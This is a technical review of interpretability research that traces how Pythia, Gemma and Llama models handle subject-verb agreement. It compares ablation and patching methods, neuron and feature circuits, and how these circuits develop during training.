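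The project shows that a method can work on carefully paired sentences but be of little use on ordinary text, where people would most want an explanation. Its five prompts are too few to show that feature circuits cannot explain whole predictions.

### When two ablations disagree

Even the claim that a certain head produces a certain feature can depend on the kind of ablation. In May 2026, an independent researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and tested it on 2,000 sequences of the form "A B … A". The feature that stood out most was active when a word or phrase repeated, as at the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." The researcher then ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in this feature's activity:

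| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, while mean ablation suggests that no head in the layer does. The researcher trusts the mean-ablation result more because of the usual objection to zero ablation.

An example shows how both results could be right. Suppose head 3 adds 0.9 to the feature on one text and 1.1 on another, and everything else adds 0.8 on both. The feature's average activity is 1.8. Setting the head's output to zero reduces the average to 0.8, a fall of 56%. Setting it to its own average of 1.0 leaves the feature's average at 1.8. The head accounts for much of the feature's activity, but its contribution changes little between the texts.

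That does not settle whether the head detects repetition, because all the test sequences end in a repeated token and the averages came from the same sequences. If head 3 adds about 1.0 whenever a token repeats and nothing otherwise, its average may still contain the signal that mean ablation should remove. Patching in the head's output from similar texts without a repeat would show whether the head responds to repetition or adds about the same amount regardless.

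This small experiment covers one model and one layer. The main pattern held across three training runs of the SAE, but the researcher warns against relying on the exact figures. The experiment tested only the heads in layer 12, although the residual stream there also includes the output of twelve earlier layers. The two methods sometimes agree, as when ablating head 6 reduced another feature, for repeated phrasing, by about 30% in both cases. Ablating the five most relevant features lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and ablating the top 50 lowered it by 10.1, so no single feature represented induction as a whole.

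The disagreement affects some earlier claims more than others. Finlayson and colleagues used zero ablation to identify head 0.10 in every agreement structure, so part of the head's apparent importance could come from a constant output. The link between head 1.6 and the "board" feature is less doubtful, because Kissane and colleagues measured how much of the feature's variance the head explains, and a constant output has no variance.

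## Agreement traced through neurons and heads, 2025 to October 2026

In 2024, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 100 features accounted for most of it. Later work showed that this kind of gap depends heavily on how researchers define a neuron and estimate its effect. By October 2026, another group had traced agreement in a larger Pythia model from the plural noun to the verb without using a dictionary of features.

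### Relevance patching

Attribution patching estimates effects from a slope, and in a deep network its errors build up from layer to layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the method but replaced the slope with a steadier coefficient, ρ:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ρ

A backward pass through a simplified copy of the model gives ρ. The copy fixes the attention weights, the rescaling before each layer, and the "gate" inside each neuron's nonlinearity at their values on the original input.

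Attribution patching and relevance patching treat GELU, the nonlinearity in Pythia's MLPs, differently. GELU multiplies its input z by a gate between 0 and 1. At z = −1 the gate is 0.16, so the output is −0.16. Attribution patching uses the slope at that point, −0.08, and predicts that raising z from −1 to 2 would lower the output by about 0.25. Relevance patching uses the gate as its coefficient instead and predicts a rise of 0.48. The true rise is 2.11, so both estimates are poor, but relevance patching gets the sign right.

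Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Relevance patching requires no more computation than attribution patching.

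The agreement tests of relevance patching reused the 2024 dictionaries for Pythia-70M and three of the four sentence types. Relevance patching found feature circuits about as faithful as those from the ten-point average of slopes, with much less computation, and it found more faithful neuron circuits than the average did. But the gap between features and neurons in the main comparison hardly changed, so a better estimate of each neuron's effect was not enough to close it in this model.

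### Which numbers count as neurons

An MLP works in two steps:

h = nonlinearity(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out h

Individual coordinates of h are more likely to correspond to distinct meanings than coordinates of the output, because W_out mixes the coordinates of h together. Marks and colleagues counted the output's coordinates as neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two choices in Llama 3.1 8B on the 2024 agreement sentences. When they estimated effects as the 2024 study had, circuits built from the numbers in h were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to relevance patching closed the remaining gap in size with the SAE circuits. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed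 almost all of the model's performance.

Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. Gemma-2-2B is the more useful check because the 2024 study needed around 50,000 neurons to explain half of that model's performance. Much of that number probably reflects the choice of coordinates rather than how the model handles agreement. Arora and colleagues did not test Pythia-70M, whose MLPs have a simpler design, so it is unclear how far the figure of 1,500 would fall.

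Their 200 neurons also can't be compared directly with the 100 features. Their experiment ablated only MLP neurons and let the attention heads run as usual, while the 2024 circuits also had to include the parts that carry information through attention and the residual stream. The comparison within their own study, between neurons and SAE features for the same MLPs, is valid.

The identified neurons seem to act in a familiar order. In "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons respond to the subject's number at "secretaries" and again at "near", and neurons in the last few layers affect the verb form at "cars". Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages and matters at both "secretaries" and "near".

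Other neurons are harder to label. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English, while its positive values seem to go with Spanish and Portuguese words for "can". There are also too many connections for anyone to read. Reaching a faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

### Learned early, reorganised later

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) produced a much smaller diagram for Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with 8 heads each. They also tracked agreement during the training of this model and of ten Pythia-410M models with different random seeds. Their sentences each contain two nouns for people, as in "The guard near the doctors", and each is matched with a sentence that differs only in the subject's number.

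They measure the model's preference with the agreement gap, G. This is the log probability of the verb that fits the original subject minus that of the verb that fits the partner's subject, averaged over sentences. Two scores then describe any set of parts C:

necessity = (G(original) − G(original, with C set to its average)) / G(original)

sufficiency = (G(original) − G(original, with C taken from the partner)) / (G(original) − G(partner))

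Necessity is 100% if averaging C's values leaves the model with no preference. Sufficiency is 100% if transplanting C's values from the partner changes the preference as much as changing the noun does. Measuring sufficiency, unlike faithfulness, does not require ablating the rest of the model.

At step 512 of 143,000, every model still preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was right on both members of 99.0% of pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. Performance then stayed roughly level, ending at 94.8% and 91.7%. The parts responsible for it kept changing, as the figures for Pythia-1B show:

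| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The second column gives the approximate number of top-ranked neurons at the subject needed for both scores to reach 50%. For each head, the table gives the lower of its two scores.

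The neuron count drops steeply until step 18,000 and then fluctuates slightly. Of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000, 18 are still in the final set. A smaller count means that fewer neurons are enough to control the verb, but the others may still respond to grammatical number.

In eight of the ten smaller models, the count was between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 and fell to between 6 and 58 by the end. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which almost entirely different neurons took over and the count rose again. One of these two also lost much of its ability to do agreement and then relearned it.

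The heads are less stable. In six of the ten smaller models, the leading head at step 2,000 no longer led at the end of training, and the top three changed in all ten. In three of the six, the lead passed to an earlier layer, as in Pythia-1B, but in two it passed to a later one. The move from 15.7 to 13.7 in Pythia-1B's training run therefore doesn't establish a general shift toward earlier layers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's agreement head in Gemma 2B is also numbered 13.7, by coincidence.

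To connect the two changes, Yao and colleagues changed one neuron at a time and repeated the test with a head blocked from passing the change on:

effect through the head = sufficiency of the neuron − its sufficiency with the head blocked

Early in training, the important neurons act mostly through head 15.7. Later, many act through both 15.7 and 13.7, and by the end most act through 13.7. The model seems to keep its number neurons but change which heads carry their signal to the verb.

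The new route lets neurons in layers 14 and 15 process the output of head 13.7 before the model chooses the verb. Head 15.7 doesn't allow this step. Layer 15 is the last layer, and Pythia models run a layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so no neuron receives the head's output, which can only affect the verb directly. This can't be a general reason for the change, since in some of the smaller models the leading head stayed in the last layers or moved towards them. Yao and colleagues suggest that an early, somewhat accidental circuit serves as a scaffold for a sparser one, but they leave this to future work.

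### "The keys to the cabinet"

The final circuit in Pythia-1B has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is "keys" and the model predicts the verb at "cabinet".

The ten neurons, in layers 1 to 12, become active at "keys". Yao and colleagues recorded their activations on 447 nouns, in both singular and plural, and on 144 words that are not nouns. Each neuron averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns and close to zero on everything else. For example, neuron 5060 in layer 9 averaged 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. These neurons detect plurals, but they do not distinguish a singular noun such as "key" from a word that has no grammatical number.

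At "cabinet", head 13.7 brings in the subject's number, mostly from "keys" but also from "to", which accounts for about half as much of the head's effect as "keys" does. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 then becomes active, raising the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowering those of "is", "was" and "has".

If the subject is "key", the ten plural detectors stay near zero. This changes the output of head 13.7, and two other neurons in layer 14, 4146 and 6888, become active and promote singular verbs. So this circuit marks a singular subject only by the absence of a plural signal, and has neurons specific to the singular only at the end.

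Finlayson and colleagues had suggested the opposite for GPT-2, that the plural is the default and the singular is the form the model needs to detect. Yao and colleagues searched sentences with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so they had a fair chance of finding singular detectors. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar bias towards marking the plural in the features of Pythia-70M.

Five of the eight neurons at "cabinet" reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects. Ablating all five increased the agreement gap by about 25%. They resemble the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, and as with those heads, it is unclear why the model has them.

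The plural detectors might also explain some of the model's mistakes. At the end of training, the errors came from sentences whose two nouns differ in number, such as "The key to the cabinets". The detectors would presumably also be active at "cabinets", where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues did not test this.

### How much the circuit accounts for

Yao and colleagues judged the circuit against a larger set of parts, which they call the circuit's scope: every MLP neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, head 13.7, and every MLP neuron in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. The scope has about 115,000 neurons, compared with 18 in the circuit. The original gap was 3.48, and on the partner sentences it was −3.48.

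| Parts changed | Gap with averages | Necessity | Gap with partner's values | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 13.7 alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| Circuit | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Full scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

For example, the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%, and its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. The 18 neurons and the head therefore have nearly as much effect as the full scope.

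However, head 13.7 contributes most of this by itself. Once an experiment replaces the head's output, the plural detectors can no longer affect the verb through that head, so the circuit's scores are weak evidence that these ten neurons are the ones that matter. The tests that blocked the head are better evidence, because they show individual neurons acting through it. The earlier table gives a count of 31 neurons. If it takes roughly that many top-ranked neurons at the subject to reach 50% without the head's help, the ten in the circuit probably control less than half of the preference by themselves.

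In another test, Yao and colleagues left the circuit unchanged and gave all the other MLP neurons in the scope the values they had on random sentences. The gap was 3.54 when those sentences had a subject of the opposite number and 3.68 when the number was the same, so the other neurons seem to matter little. But it is unclear whether head 13.7 could respond to the changed neurons at the subject. If it kept its original output, the test provides little evidence about those neurons.

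### Other sentences

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases. They then tested it on other kinds, including 80 sentences from Wikipedia for which they wrote the partners by hand:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
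| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Verb directly after subject | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia (WikiText) | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked about equally well with 13 new subjects (82% sufficient) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%).

They also took the circuit's values from one type of sentence and inserted them into another. Values from relative clauses changed the verb after a prepositional phrase 95 to 97% as much as changing the subject would have. Values from prepositional phrases changed the verb 72% as much after object relative clauses and 78% as much after subject relative clauses. Marks and colleagues had shown that their circuits for these structures share most of their features. These results show something they had not, that the shared parts largely carry the same signal, at least in Pythia-1B.

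Values from sentences with nothing between subject and verb, such as "The guard", transferred less well, at 53 to 59%. This is consistent with the model relying less on moving grammatical number in those sentences.

The circuit clearly failed only when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, although the model itself still did well. With other additions, such as an adjective or an opening phrase, sufficiency stayed between 81 and 88%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit work only after a noun phrase, but the circuit also handles object relative clauses, which end in a verb. The model may use different neurons after adverbs, and a new search at that position could find them.

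### One direction in one head

Head 13.7 collects a vector of 256 numbers at the last word before writing to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues looked for a single direction v in this vector that carries grammatical number. They used distributed alignment search, which trains v so that swapping only this component between paired sentences changes the verb:

new x = x + (x′·v − x·v) v

Here x is the vector for the original sentence and x′ is the vector for its partner. In an invented example where x·v is 3 after "keys" and x′·v is −1 after "key", the swap subtracts 4v from x and leaves the other 255 dimensions unchanged.

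On new sentences, swapping this one component gave a sufficiency of 71%, against 68% for swapping the whole vector. Setting it to its average gave a necessity of 71%, against 67% for the whole vector. The other 255 dimensions together had a sufficiency of −3% and a necessity of −5%, so if they have any effect, they slightly oppose agreement.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's steering experiment in Gemma 2B did not show whether the agreement head also carries grammatical number outside the direction they found. The test of the remaining dimensions largely rules this out for head 13.7 in Pythia-1B.

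Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched heads in several multilingual models across 29 languages and found that languages whose verbs change with the subject tend to rely on similar heads for agreement. They explicitly asked the models to conjugate verbs, so the result may not hold for ordinary sentences.

### Choices made by hand and missing parts

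Relevance patching supplied most of the candidates for the final circuit. Yao and colleagues chose to build the circuit around head 13.7 and added a few neurons by hand because their output pointed along the direction for number. They then removed the three of the 21 candidates that made the least difference, leaving 18 neurons. They acknowledge these judgement calls and say that a smaller or better circuit may exist. The choices probably did not distort the result much, since all 18 neurons are among the top 35 in two versions of relevance patching and in a ranking based on average slopes.

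Yao and colleagues also state that the circuit is only part of the agreement mechanism. It omits head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition, which carry part of the signal. It also omits the first MLP, because ablating that MLP at the subject harms the model's predictions in general. They think this MLP may first register the subject's number. Marks and colleagues had also left the early steps untested.

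The circuit also does not explain why head 13.7 attends to "keys" and "to" instead of "cabinet". Relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, so the search would have missed any neurons whose only role is to mark the edge of a phrase and direct the head to the subject.

The signal at the preposition, however, supports part of the boundary pathway that Marks and colleagues proposed for Pythia-70M. In Pythia-1B, changing only what head 13.7 reads at the preposition shifts the choice of verb. This effect grew from almost nothing at step 5,000 to about half the subject's effect by the end of training. Using ordinary activations and no dictionary, the experiment confirms that grammatical number can reach the verb through the preposition, although in a larger model than Pythia-70M. It does not show that the model treats the preposition as a boundary.

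## Agreement re-examined with features, November 2026

In November 2026, Solinsky and Pakhomov re-examined subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the small model in which Marks and colleagues had traced it in 2024. Using new dictionaries and a stricter measure of effects, they found that the model marks plural nouns and mostly treats the singular as a default. They also found a route from subject to verb that explains some of the model's mistakes.

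Their dictionaries cover the output of every attention layer and every MLP. They left out the residual stream, which they consider harder to interpret because it mixes the outputs of all earlier layers. They added one dictionary for the word embeddings and one for the unembedding matrix, which holds a vector for every token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. A feature in the unembedding dictionary is a direction that many tokens' vectors share, such as those of singular verbs. A feature name like 4:attn:429 gives the layer (counting from zero), the part of the layer and the feature's number. In these names, "we" stands for the embeddings and "wu" for the unembedding matrix.

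Nearly all the dictionaries explain 80 to 90% of the variance. Dictionaries for an untrained copy of Pythia-70M did about as well, so evidence that the features mean anything has to come from experiments, not from this figure.

### 367 verbs instead of one

Three of the four sentence sets come from Marks and colleagues and cover agreement across a prepositional phrase, across a relative clause and within a relative clause. The fourth has 200 sentence pairs with longer relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". The two sentences in a pair differ only in the number (singular or plural) of the noun that the verb must agree with.

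Marks and colleagues had compared one pair of verb forms per sentence, such as "does" and "do". Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that a single pair mixes grammatical number with other properties of the verb. "Is" and "are", for instance, often introduce a progressive form like "is running". They therefore used 367 pairs in which both forms are single tokens, leaving out words like "houses" that are often nouns. Each pair contributes

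contribution = w · ln(p(singular form) / p(plural form))

w = −1 / ln(p(singular form) + p(plural form))

The weight w is larger for verbs that the model is likely to use, because its choices between forms of unlikely verbs are noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for example, Pythia gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. A pair of verb forms with a total probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and one with a total of 0.0001 gets 0.11, so likely verbs count for more, but unlikely ones still affect the result.

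The sum of these contributions, B, measures how strongly the model prefers singular verbs. To test a feature, the researchers give it the value it has on the partner sentence and see how far B moves:

singularising strength = (B(plural sentence, feature from singular) − B(plural sentence)) / (B(singular sentence) − B(plural sentence))

The pluralising strength is the same calculation in the other direction. Both have the same form as the sufficiency score that Yao and colleagues used a month earlier. A feature counts as important if either strength exceeds 0.2. To find links between features, the researchers replaced B with a later feature. For example, in the relative-clause sentences, setting the plural-noun feature 0:mlp:134 to its singular value moves the plural-verb feature 5:attn:966 about 75% of the way to its own singular value.

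B also includes penalties that shrink the score when a change to a feature alters the total probability of a verb pair or of all other words. These penalties can produce a singularising strength even when the model's choice between singular and plural has not changed. Suppose B is −2 on a plural sentence and 2 on its singular partner, and a change keeps every ratio of singular to plural forms the same but disturbs the model enough to halve the score. B then rises to −1, which gives a singularising strength of 0.25. Swapping one feature between nearly identical sentences probably causes little disturbance, but strengths just above 0.2 deserve some caution.

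### Why slopes were not enough

Solinsky and Pakhomov first tried to find the important features from gradients, as most feature-level studies do. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, the 60 strongest candidates included three plural-noun features in the first MLP (0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829). For verbs inside a relative clause, the same search found only 0:mlp:134 of the three. But when they patched the other two at full strength, both had strong effects there too.

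Marks and colleagues had already switched from using the slope at a single point to averaging slopes at ten points, because they had the same problem in the first MLP. The new result is therefore only weak evidence against their circuits.

Solinsky and Pakhomov measured all the strengths they report with full activation patching. But patching every feature at every position would have taken too much computation, so they first screened features by gradient. A feature passed only if it had one of the 100 most positive or 100 most negative slopes at its position. Their search can therefore still miss features for the reason they identified.

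### Features that can change the verb but don't

Feature 4:mlp:961 shows why even a strong effect from full patching can mislead. In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", raising this feature at "like" makes plural verbs much more likely. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the feature's ordinary activity follows the number of "managers", not the number of "athlete" as the patching effect might suggest. The next verb has to agree with "athlete", so this feature cannot help the model choose it and could, if anything, contribute to errors.

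The researchers therefore required a feature's ordinary values to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences. They measured this with Cliff's delta:

δ = p(a plural sentence has the higher value) − p(a singular sentence has the higher value)

The probabilities are for pairs of sentences, one drawn at random from each group. If the plural sentence has the higher value in 90% of pairs and the singular sentence has it in the other 10%, δ is 0.8. They kept features with δ above 0.7 or below −0.7.

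The filter matters most when researchers choose a feature's strength themselves, as they do when steering a model. It would have made less difference in the 2024 study, which always took the replacement value from the partner sentence. Changing "athlete" to "athletes" barely affects 4:mlp:961, so that feature's estimated effect would have been close to zero even without the filter.

Like the 2024 method, the filter misses purely structural features, so their absence from the new circuits is no evidence that Pythia lacks them.

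### Plural marked, singular by default

In three of the four sentence sets, every noun feature the search found activated strongly on plural nouns and weakly on singular ones. In the fourth set, which used long relative clauses, the search also found some singular noun features.

The plural features divide the vocabulary roughly by topic. The words that activate we:108 most are people and organisations, such as "children" and "employers". Those for we:1173 are mostly objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and those for we:365 often have to do with art, learning or religion. But these lists are a poor guide to where a feature matters. Feature we:1173 had a strong effect in all four sets, even though many of the subjects are people.

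Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia adds a mark to plural nouns and leaves singular ones unmarked. An SAE could produce this pattern on its own, because most tokens are not plural nouns. Its training might let the constant offset represent the singular and produce features only for the plural. But Yao and colleagues found the ten plural detectors in Pythia-1B without a dictionary, which largely answers this objection.

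The model also defaults to singular verbs. Feature wu:3016 promotes singular verbs such as "is", "includes" and "says", and it is active by default when a verb is due. In all four sets, the most important effect of a plural noun was to suppress this feature. Features that promote plural verbs mattered less. What activates wu:3016 is unknown, because the study didn't compare texts where a verb comes next with texts where something else does.

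The difference between suppressing singular verbs and promoting plural ones may partly reflect how the dictionary divides the model's activations into features. The model's preference depends only on the difference between the two logits, and one part of a model can change both at once, as neuron 1160 in Pythia-1B does. A default in favour of singular verbs is better supported, because Yao and colleagues' models also showed it in their behaviour before they learned agreement.

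Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) had already applied the idea of a default to LSTMs, an earlier kind of language model. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, they divided an LSTM's predictions into contributions from the input and from the model's own biases, and concluded that the model relies strongly on default reasoning for agreement and for working out what a pronoun refers to.

### Two routes to the verb

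When the verb comes directly after its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers", the model can predict the verb form at "managers" and does not have to use attention to move information from earlier words. Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a zero-hop circuit.

If other words come between subject and verb, the number has to travel. In "The secretaries near the cars", the one-hop route goes straight from "secretaries" to "cars", where attention activates plural-verb features such as 5:attn:966. The two-hop route stops at "near" on the way:

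1. At "secretaries", plural-noun features become active in the embedding and the first MLP.
2. At "near", attention in layer 2 reads the subject. A plural subject lowers 2:attn:1119, a feature that is high after singular nouns, and raises its plural counterpart, 2:attn:4007.
3. At "cars", attention in layer 4 reads what "near" now holds. Feature 2:attn:1119 would normally hold down 4:attn:429. With 1119 low and 4007 high, 4:attn:429 becomes active.
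4. Feature 4:attn:429 raises the scores of plural verbs.

One branch of this route is a double negative. In the diagram, "⊣" means "suppresses" and "→" means "promotes":

plural noun ⊣ 2:attn:1119 ⊣ 4:attn:429 → plural verb

If the subject is "secretary", nothing suppresses 2:attn:1119, so it stays high and keeps 4:attn:429 low, and the model keeps its singular default. The model therefore has a singular feature one token after the noun, even where the search found none on the noun itself. This feature doesn't need a singular noun detector to activate it if it is on by default and plural nouns turn it off.

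The double negative appeared in all three sets in which words separate subject and verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare it to chains of inhibition in biological networks. It may have a simpler explanation, because features 2:attn:1119 and 2:attn:4007 are in the same place and respond to opposite values of the same property. If their directions are nearly opposite, both features represent the same signal, and whether the route contains a double negative depends on which feature is used to describe it. The researchers do not report the angle between the two directions, which would be easy to calculate.

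They found no route with more than two hops, and every two-hop route they found went through the token after the subject. Even in the 11-token sentences, every important feature was on the subject, on "that" or on the last token. This is somewhat surprising, since the longer clauses have many other tokens where the model could store the number. The gradient screen may have missed some important features on those tokens.

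The route diagrams mostly do not name attention heads, but Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained dictionaries on the vectors each head copies. In about 54% of the links across a relative clause, one feature in one head accounted for more than half the effect. They had too many such results to summarise and left them for later work. Their dictionaries for queries and keys had failed, so the study does not explain why the heads attend to the subject or to the token after it.

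### "The lawyers that the minister"

The two-hop route can lead the model to the wrong verb. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next word should be a singular verb such as "likes", because its subject is "minister". The zero-hop circuit at "minister" favours the singular, but the two-hop route is also mildly active and brings in the plural from "lawyers".

The reason is that a plural subject activates 4:attn:429 on every token of the relative clause, as Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the long sentences. This is a reasonable way to solve the main task. The model has no access to later tokens, so it cannot reliably identify the last token before the main verb, and having the number on every token covers all the cases. However, the number is then also present at "minister", where it interferes.

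Removing 4:attn:429 at "minister" raised the model's preference for singular verbs and eliminated much of the distraction. The route promotes plural verbs more effectively than singular ones. The researchers think this is why "The lawyers that the minister" is harder for the model than "The lawyer that the ministers", where the interfering noun, "lawyer", is singular.

The rise in singular verbs is weak evidence alone, because removing a feature that promotes plural verbs should have this effect in almost any context. The stronger evidence is that the feature is ordinarily active inside the clause and that its activity there depends on the main subject. A more independent experiment, using no features, would replace the information "minister" receives from "that" in the plural sentence with the information it receives from "that" in "The lawyer that the minister". If the two-hop route causes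 the distraction, the model should become more likely to predict "likes".

This mistake differs from the ones that remained in Pythia-1B, which occurred in sentences like "The key to the cabinets", where the interfering noun comes right before the verb. In "The lawyers that the minister", the interfering noun comes first, and the model carries its plural number too far forward, to the verb that should agree with "minister".

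A larger model may avoid some of this distraction. The features that track number in Gemma-2-2B switch off on a singular phrase inside a plural one, so they would be off at "minister", where the plural "lawyers" interferes. Nobody has tested whether Gemma is less prone to this distraction or whether these features are the reason.

### Gemma and Llama

To see whether the default singular was peculiar to a small model, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained dictionaries on the word embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gradients had missed important features in both models, so they patched every feature in turn, 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. The table gives the singularising strength of each model's main number feature, followed by its pluralising strength:

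| Model | Feature | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a relative clause | Within a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | we:97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | we:533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

All three features are high for plural nouns. A strength of 1.10 means that the change made the model prefer singular verbs slightly more than it does after a real singular noun. Gemma had two weaker number features, both plural, and Llama had three. One of Llama's, we:5548, was the only singular feature in any model's embeddings, and it mattered only within a relative clause.

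In Pythia and Gemma, turning a plural noun singular worked better than turning a singular noun plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as further evidence that the plural is marked, but the connection is not obvious. If a single mark distinguished plural from singular nouns, adding it should work as well as removing it.

A possible explanation, based on Pythia's figures, is that the model chooses a plural verb only when the evidence for the plural passes a threshold. Pythia has eight important embedding features for agreement across a relative clause. Their singularising strengths add up to 3.6, although removing the whole plural signal should give about 1, while their pluralising strengths add up to only 0.79. A threshold would produce this kind of imbalance. Suppose a plural noun supplies three units of evidence and the model chooses a plural verb only above 2.5. Removing any one unit then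 brings back the singular, but adding one unit to a singular noun doesn't change the verb. On this reading, the model defaults to the singular in the sense that it needs several signs of the plural to choose a plural verb. Patching the features in groups of two, three and more would show whether such a threshold exists.

Llama's main feature has the opposite imbalance, so the threshold cannot be a general rule. For Llama, the evidence for a default is that the search found so few singular features.

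The larger models also had fewer number features than Pythia, which Solinsky and Pakhomov see as a hopeful sign for applying their method to even larger models. But three models from different developers, with dictionaries of different sizes, are weak evidence of a trend. The checks also covered only the embeddings, so they show how Gemma and Llama mark number on the noun, but not whether either model has the two-hop route, the double negative or Pythia's distractor feature.

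### Duplicates and missed features

Several of Pythia's features are probably duplicates. The plural-noun features 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 had almost the same effects on everything later in the model, and the plural-verb features 5:attn:966 and 5:attn:993 were always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAEs split single features in two. Makelov and colleagues had seen the same thing with features for the order of names. Splitting makes the circuits look more complicated than they are. It also affects the measurements, because changing one of two features with similar directions partly changes the other.

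The dictionaries may also list the same feature separately in different layers. Features in layers 4 and 5 that promote verb forms write in nearly the same directions that the unembedding matrix reads, so the researchers think these should count as features of the unembedding. The number of boxes in a diagram is therefore a poor measure of how many steps the model takes.

Features that the search missed are harder to assess. In Pythia's embeddings, patching every feature found nothing that the screened search had missed. In Gemma and Llama, it found more, especially for verbs within a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this to gradients that shrink toward the early layers, which would be a smaller problem in a six-layer model. Still, nobody has run the full search on Pythia's attention and MLP features. The researchers also found some features that affect the choice of verb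 but have no strong link to the rest of the circuit, so they could see some of the gaps in the diagrams.

They do not report a faithfulness score. The strengths they report show what single features can do while the rest of the model, including whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct, runs as usual. This avoids the problem that error terms in the residual stream caused in 2024, but it does not show how much of agreement the two routes explain together.

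### Three accounts of agreement

| | Marks and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Solinsky and Pakhomov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-1B | Pythia-70M |
| Parts | Features | Neurons and heads | Features |
| At the subject | Features for the noun's number | Neurons active on plurals | Mostly plural features |
| At the start of the phrase | Boundary features | Number signal that head 13.7 reads | One singular and one plural feature |
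| Where the model chooses the verb | Features that promote matching forms | Neurons for plural and for singular verbs | Suppression of a singular default, plus plural features |

The 2024 boundary features and the middle step of the new two-hop route are both at the token after the subject, such as "that" or "near". Marks and colleagues named their features after the start of the phrase, although these must also respond to the subject's number, which is what Solinsky and Pakhomov named theirs after. The two groups may well have found the same signal and labelled different aspects of it. Both worked on Pythia-70M, so comparing the directions of their features would largely settle this.

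It is unclear whether the model treats this token as a boundary. In every sentence with a route through it, the token both follows the subject and starts the phrase. A sentence beginning "The people here that the minister likes" would separate these two positions. If the number information passes through "here", the route depends on being next to the noun, and if it passes through "that", the model is using the start of the clause.

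Results from Yao and colleagues hint that the signal can appear later than the word right after the subject. They measured it at the last word of the preposition, and four of their six prepositions have more than one word, such as "in front of". But they averaged over all six, so the signal could come mostly from the one-word prepositions, "near" and "behind".

Evidence from both features and ordinary model components now supports two findings. The first is that the models mark plural nouns but not singular ones. The second is that information about the subject's grammatical number can reach the verb through a word after the subject, which Yao and colleagues confirmed by changing only what attention head 13.7 reads at the preposition. The two kinds of evidence come from Pythia models of different sizes.

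In the new study, Solinsky and Pakhomov also test a step that the other two studies had not, and show that changing single features in the embedding is enough to shift the verb. Number information would be expected to start in the embedding, since "key" and "keys" are different tokens. In Pythia, the first MLP reads only the embedding, so the features it adds at the subject also depend on that word alone.

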